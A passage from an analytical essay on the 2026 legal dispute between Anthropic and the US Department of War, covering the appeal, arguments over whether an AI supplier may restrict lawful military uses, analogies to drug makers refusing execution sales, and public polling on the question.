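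The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was still growing. Lin gave these little weight because she had blocked the measures by then. But she had not blocked the exclusion under the 2018 Act, which stayed in force throughout. The growth suggests that Anthropic could bear the loss of the department's business, and that the order requiring every defence contractor to choose between the company and the military was the greater danger. The appeals court's description of the harm as contained was probably fair for the exclusion it was reviewing.

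Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which used Mythos to defend computer systems against attack. Anthropic had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met White House officials for what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" discussions. News reports said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had started using it.

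Lin asked why a government would work on such projects with a company it believed to be a potential saboteur, and found no evidence that answered the question. Officials could reply that finding weaknesses in software differs from relying on a model in battle, and that the department was mostly worried about battle. That would explain why the department wanted to stop using Claude for operations, but it fits poorly with a directive for every agency to stop using it for anything.

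### The appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the circuit's own cases and Lin's ruling. The department declined to comment.

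Full courts rarely rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one had a good chance of a rehearing because the D.C. Circuit had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Unless the full court steps in, the department can keep excluding Claude indefinitely.

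## Should a supplier have any say over lawful government uses?

The judges in the Anthropic cases ruled on what the law let the government do to a supplier, not on whether a supplier should have a say over lawful uses of its product. The public debate has tended to mix three questions: whether a company may set conditions or refuse to sell, whether the government may then stop buying from it, and whether the government may punish it.

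Writers on both sides mostly agree that a company may refuse to sell to the government and that the government may choose another vendor. Joel Thayer of AFPI, the think tank that backed the government in court, wrote that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". Tuccille's *The Federal Government's Crusade Against Anthropic Raises First Amendment Concerns* defends Anthropic and says that buyers have a matching right to choose among vendors. They disagree about whether the government may punish a vendor over its limits on use. Thayer thinks a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates a risk the government may act on. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) argues that Anthropic had no business drawing its red lines, but still calls the designation "a brazen abuse of power".

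Most arguments against giving a supplier a say, if they succeed, are therefore reasons for the government to buy elsewhere. Punishing the company requires a further reason, such as evidence that it is dangerous, and has a downside for the government too. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade groups warned that companies would ask whether government work was worth the risk if an agency could turn a disagreement over contract terms into a security finding. If some companies stopped doing that work, the government would have fewer alternatives the next time a supplier refused.

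A government can also avoid disputes with individual suppliers by setting one rule for all of them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reported that officials were preparing purchasing rules that would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. The rules would not punish any company, but they would prevent every AI vendor from putting conditions on lawful use when selling to the government.

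### Who answers for the use of force?

Amy Zegart, a foreign policy scholar at the Hoover Institution, objected that a company "elected by nobody" should not dictate the conditions under which the government protects American lives. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that elected leaders and their appointees bear responsibility for the use of force because they, unlike contractors, answer to voters.

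The economist David Henderson, in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, replied to Zegart that Anthropic was only stating its own limits, since the Pentagon could find another supplier and did. He compared the company to people deciding whether to join the Army, who are also unelected but have some say in the nation's defence when they stay out. If too few join, the government can't carry on the war, which he considers a form of accountability that sometimes works better than voting. The comparison helps him less than he thinks, because a recruit may stay out for any reason but can't choose his wars once he joins, whereas Anthropic wanted to join on conditions.

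Gantt's version of the objection is harder to answer because he agrees with both of Anthropic's restrictions. He calls such limits "reverse regulation", in which private firms set the terms on which public institutions may use a technology. A new chief executive could quietly change them, and shareholders may dislike paying for them. His most original point is that if the department had agreed to Anthropic's terms, no legislator would have held a hearing and voters would have learned nothing about the administration's approach to military AI. He contrasts this with the 1970s, when the Church Committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and public anger led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978.

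The record partly supports Gantt, since the two restrictions drew little notice until the press reported the dispute. But he concedes that the standoff produced "a spectacle". His argument therefore counts against a restriction that the customer quietly accepts, and much less against a public refusal, through which voters learned what the department wanted. He also goes too far in saying the public has no way to hold a supplier to account. Tuccille recalls that Home Depot, which had long avoided federal business because of the paperwork, reversed its policy after a public outcry during the Iraq war.

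The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) objected to the word "democracy" in these arguments. He argued that it is undemocratic for a state to make people work on projects they oppose, or to crush them for declining. He added that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits as a check on a less scrupulous successor. Leamer's accountability argument also has a gap. The demand for "any lawful use" came from one cabinet secretary's memorandum. Congress had not voted to allow either of the uses that Anthropic ruled out, so the company refused the executive branch without overriding a decision by Congress.

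In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson argued from the state's interest in protecting its power. As Wiblin summarizes him, if AI is as powerful as Anthropic's chief executive says, a company that builds it is creating a rival to the state. No state will tolerate that, so the company must submit or expect the government to try to destroy it. Wiblin answered that this may predict how governments behave without showing that they behave rightly. The argument also fits the facts badly, because a government worried about private power on that scale would have regulated every AI company, not just the one that refused a clause.

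### Vetoes that other voters would hate

Tuccille mentions Barrett Firearms, which for years has refused to sell to agencies in places that bar civilians from owning large-bore guns. People who applaud Anthropic for protecting Americans from surveillance may be less pleased when a gunmaker penalizes a police force for its state's gun laws. Matt Watkins, a critic of the Pentagon, argued in Washington Monthly that a Turkish arms maker that forbade the resale of its weapons to Greece, a NATO ally, would be exercising a private veto over military decisions, however good its principles. Tuccille defends Barrett's right to refuse as well as Anthropic's. That position is consistent, and it is tolerable as long as the police can buy rifles from another company.

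The law professor Eric Berger raised the same problem in his study of lethal injection, that private refusals can frustrate a policy that legislatures have passed and courts have upheld. The objection applies more strongly to the drug makers than to Anthropic, because the death penalty states had written lethal injection into law and Nebraska's voters had restored capital punishment.

One reply is that a law allowing executions doesn't oblige any particular person to help with one. Federal law lets prison staff, and people who work for prison contractors, decline on moral or religious grounds to take part in an execution. If Congress can excuse a guard, it is hard to see why a manufacturer's refusal should count as an attack on democracy. But a sole manufacturer's refusal, unlike a single guard's, can stop every execution in the country for a time. Berger objects to the size of that effect,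 which grows with the company's market share.

### Soldiers in the middle of an operation

Thayer mainly argues that a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it never intends sabotage. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, added that simple-looking terms require hard judgments. Under a rule against targeting innocent civilians, somebody must decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and he thinks elected leaders should make those decisions. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) similarly called "fully autonomous weapons" a technically imprecise term, and said that the military wants to avoid restrictions set in advance because nobody can predict future combat.

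Wiblin thought this could be a good reason to end the contract and find an easier supplier. But he pointed out that Anthropic's contract did not let it cut the military off suddenly, and that the government had since accepted the same termination terms from OpenAI.

The danger to soldiers depends on how the supplier enforces its limit. A company puts itself in the chain of command if it can switch off a service during an attack or expects a telephone call before each exception. It stays out if it forbids a category of use in writing and can respond to a breach only by suing or declining to renew. Luckey's point about vague words still applies to written limits, because an officer may hesitate over whether a mission falls inside the forbidden category. But armed forces already follow vague rules, including the law of war, which their own lawyers interpret. A contract could let those lawyers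 interpret its limits too. OpenAI did roughly that. According to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon*, it let the Pentagon define what counts as "lawful" surveillance and autonomous weapons. The drawback is that such a limit restrains the military only as much as the military wishes.

### Conscience, and who has one

Tuccille quotes the writer Walter Donway as saying that the Pentagon would let the company sell, "but only on terms that dissolve its own ethical boundaries". Both men treat a firm's scruples like a person's. A sceptic can answer that a company has shareholders and a marketing department, and may refuse to protect its image. *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, accepts that motive and says that companies like Anthropic should posture to win buyers' confidence. The drug makers' history suggests that motives matter little here.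 Many refused partly to please investors, and nobody proposed making them sell for that reason.

Several voters who spoke to one pollster objected instead that Anthropic had taken the government's $200 million and could not then say how to use the product. One compared it to a fork maker forbidding customers to eat right-handed. The complaint would be fair if Anthropic had added conditions after taking the money. But the restrictions were already in its usage policy when the department signed, and the department later wanted to change the terms.

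Watkins reports that some scholars make the conscience argument on constitutional grounds. In *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot compel someone to create expressive work that contradicts their values. These scholars say that making Anthropic retrain Claude without its principles would be compulsion of this kind. Others answer that a model's output inside a military system is conduct rather than the company's speech. Either way, the argument applies only to compulsion and gives a supplier no right to a contract.

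### Reliability, and gaps in the law

Dario Amodei's least political argument was that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A maker often knows a product's faults better than its buyer does, and a buyer who ignores a warning about them puts other people at risk. The Internet Governance Project replied that autonomous strike systems are already used in Ukraine, where they hit three or four times as many targets. Those systems mostly do one narrow job, so their record is little evidence that a general-purpose language model would be reliable.

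Some experts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) blamed years of AI marketing for persuading the government to use the technology for high-stakes tasks. That makes the companies' warnings look late, though they could still be right.

The argument that a product is too unreliable for a particular use justifies restricting it only until the product improves. It also supports a warning more directly than a ban, because the military tests each version of Claude and could decide to accept the risk, much as a commander may exceed an aircraft's rated load. The reason to favour a ban is that a weapon that misidentifies people endangers bystanders who never agreed to the risk, whereas an overloaded aircraft endangers its own crew.

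Amodei argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. Agencies can buy personal data from brokers that they would need a warrant to collect themselves, and AI can combine scattered purchases into a detailed picture of one person's life. DW reported that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". But if combining purchased data is lawful, Parnell's assurance may not cover it, and Anthropic wanted its restriction to do so. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* defended that restriction as in line with existing constitutional limits, rather than a new principle of the company's own.

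The usual answer is to change the law. Schneier's site says that if the public finds a military use of AI unacceptable, it should pass new restrictions. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but still holds that legislatures, treaties and the public should set the limits. Few people on Anthropic's side would dispute that the limits belong in law, but they disagree with Gantt about what suppliers should do until Congress acts. He thinks private limits in the meantime give an illusion of protection and remove the pressure for a statute. His only evidence for this is the history of one statute, and a supplier that dropped its limits to provoke Congress would be putting other people's privacy at risk without knowing whether Congress would act.

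### Is an AI model like an aircraft or an anaesthetic?

In his version of the aircraft analogy, Leamer writes that nobody asks the mechanic who tunes a fighter jet to approve the flight path, or the baker who supplies the mess hall to approve the rules of engagement. He praises Ford for building B-24 bombers at Willow Run without asking to see the target lists. Ford is an awkward example, because a year or so earlier Henry Ford had refused to build engines for Britain over who would use them. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* makes the same point about products, saying that tanks and hand grenades do not come with ethical guard rails.

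The mechanic analogy works better against a supplier that wants to approve missions than against one that rules out a category of work beforehand. A mechanic doesn't sign off on the flight path, but he can decline to work on bombers at all. According to Watkins, Amodei similarly replied that Anthropic was declining to build a product without certain safety limits, as an arms maker might decline to make a particular weapon.

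An aircraft also differs from a language model in what its maker has to decide. Boeing can deliver a plane that will fly to any target, but an AI developer can't deliver a model with no dispositions. Training settles which requests the model will decline, and even a model that declines almost nothing is the result of a choice. Leamer's argument implies that the government should make that choice, but the aircraft analogy can't show this, because an aircraft maker has no equivalent choice to make.

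Lundbeck could argue that executing prisoners contradicted the purpose of its drug. Anthropic can't make that argument as strongly, because Claude has no single purpose and the company already let military customers use it for offensive cyber operations.

Medicine also gives limited support for a maker's control over untested uses. American doctors can legally prescribe a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved, and manufacturers don't normally stop them. The drug companies refused a use that no doctor would call treatment. An AI company relying on the anaesthetic analogy would have to show that the use it forbids is wrong in a similar way, not just untested, and that brings back the argument over who decides.

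### One supplier, a changing product, an open refusal

The best answer to most complaints about private vetoes is that the government can buy elsewhere, but this fails when there is no other supplier. When Musk declined to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea, Ukraine had no comparable network, so his decision determined what its navy could do that night. A supplier may also be one of several when a contract starts and practically the only one two years later. Watkins notes that the Pentagon could not drop Claude at once because it could not easily move the systems that used it to another vendor. An article in Lawfare argued that the government's growing dependence on AI vendors is a bigger problem for democratic accountability than the legal questions in Anthropic's case.

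A sole supplier has as much right to its moral objections as any other company, but the public has a stronger claim to override them. If a government must override them, a statute such as the Defense Production Act is a better means than a threat, because it fixes the company's duties in advance. Governments can also make this less likely to be necessary by keeping a second supplier.

A product that its maker keeps updating raises a different worry, that the vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what an armed force is able to do. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls this supplier boundary control. At the May 2026 hearing, Judge Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block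 US Supply-Risk Label*. Public purchasing guidance already suggests remedies, including control over versions, the right to return to an earlier one, and tests before a new one goes into service. These remedies deal with sudden changes but don't help a customer whose old version becomes obsolete and who distrusts the new one.

It is unclear how far Anthropic's published principles shape what the military receives. The majority of the D.C. Circuit gave weight to Claude's constitution, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* says the company had acknowledged that the document does not govern military deployments.

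Secrecy matters more morally than updating does. A buyer who knows about a restriction can plan around it, bargain over it or go elsewhere. Suppose Hospira had secretly weakened the thiopental it sent to prisons because it disapproved of executions. The prisoners would have suffocated while conscious, and the states would not have known why. The company's actual refusal was public and hurt no prisoner. Almost everyone who defends a supplier's say is defending open refusals, and it is reasonable to fear that a developer might secretly build its objections into a model.

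The law should therefore favour open refusals, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives companies less reason to be open, because candour is no defence under it. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicted that contractors would be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department, which would also give voters less of the information that Gantt wants them to have.

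### What Americans told pollsters

Three polls in early 2026 asked Americans whether AI companies should be able to limit military use of their products. Morning Consult ran one for ITIF, a technology think tank, which published it as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). YouGov ran another for the Economist, *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026), and Change Research ran the third, *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

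| Poll | Sample | Company may set limits | Military decides | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 adults | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | 1,563 adult citizens | 44% | 25% | 32% not sure |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | 42% | 17% | 23% wanted a compromise, 18% gave other answers |

The polls' wording probably helped the companies. In the text YouGov (2026) published, the alternative to company limits was that the military "should be able to use AI tools any way it wants". Change Research's option was that the military should be able to use any important American technology whether or not the company agrees, and ITIF's was to require companies to give the military full access. As published, none of these options limited the military to lawful uses, although the department had asked only for those, so none of the polls measured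 opinion on the question in dispute.

Opinion also split by party, and the split seems to have widened. On 25 February, 43 per cent of Republicans told Morning Consult that companies should be allowed to restrict how their products are used. Two days later the president called Anthropic a radical left company in a post, and in March only 24 per cent of Republicans gave YouGov a comparable answer. The questions differed, so the post may explain only part of the drop. Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but its own figures show Democrats siding with the company by 78 per cent to 4 and Republicans siding with Hegseth by 62 to 14.

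Wiblin cited the YouGov result and asked whether it was democratic to deny people what they wanted. But a plurality of 44 per cent, with a third unsure, is weak evidence of what people wanted. In the ITIF poll, 56 per cent had also heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute. By Wiblin's standard, Lundbeck would have been wrong to keep its drug from executioners, because most Americans supported the death penalty at the time.

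In two polls, more respondents opposed compelling AI companies than supported it. In the ITIF poll, 45 per cent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, and 35 per cent were in favour. The advocacy group Demand Progress commissioned the survey of 1,251 likely voters reported in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). In that survey, 53 per cent said the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations, and 66 per cent said the same about analysing Americans' personal data.

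That difference suggests that many people were judging the use, not whether suppliers should have a say. Other polls asked only about the uses. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of 2,200 adults in which 75 per cent wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions about lethal force. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, 51 per cent opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it, but opinion was evenly split on surveillance "for security purposes".

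Americans' support for the companies does not seem to come from trusting them more than the military. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adult citizens, 58 per cent trusted the military at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, compared with 47 per cent for technology companies. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, 14 per cent chose the military, 14 per cent chose AI companies, 22 per cent chose an independent scientific or ethics board, and 25 per cent were not sure.
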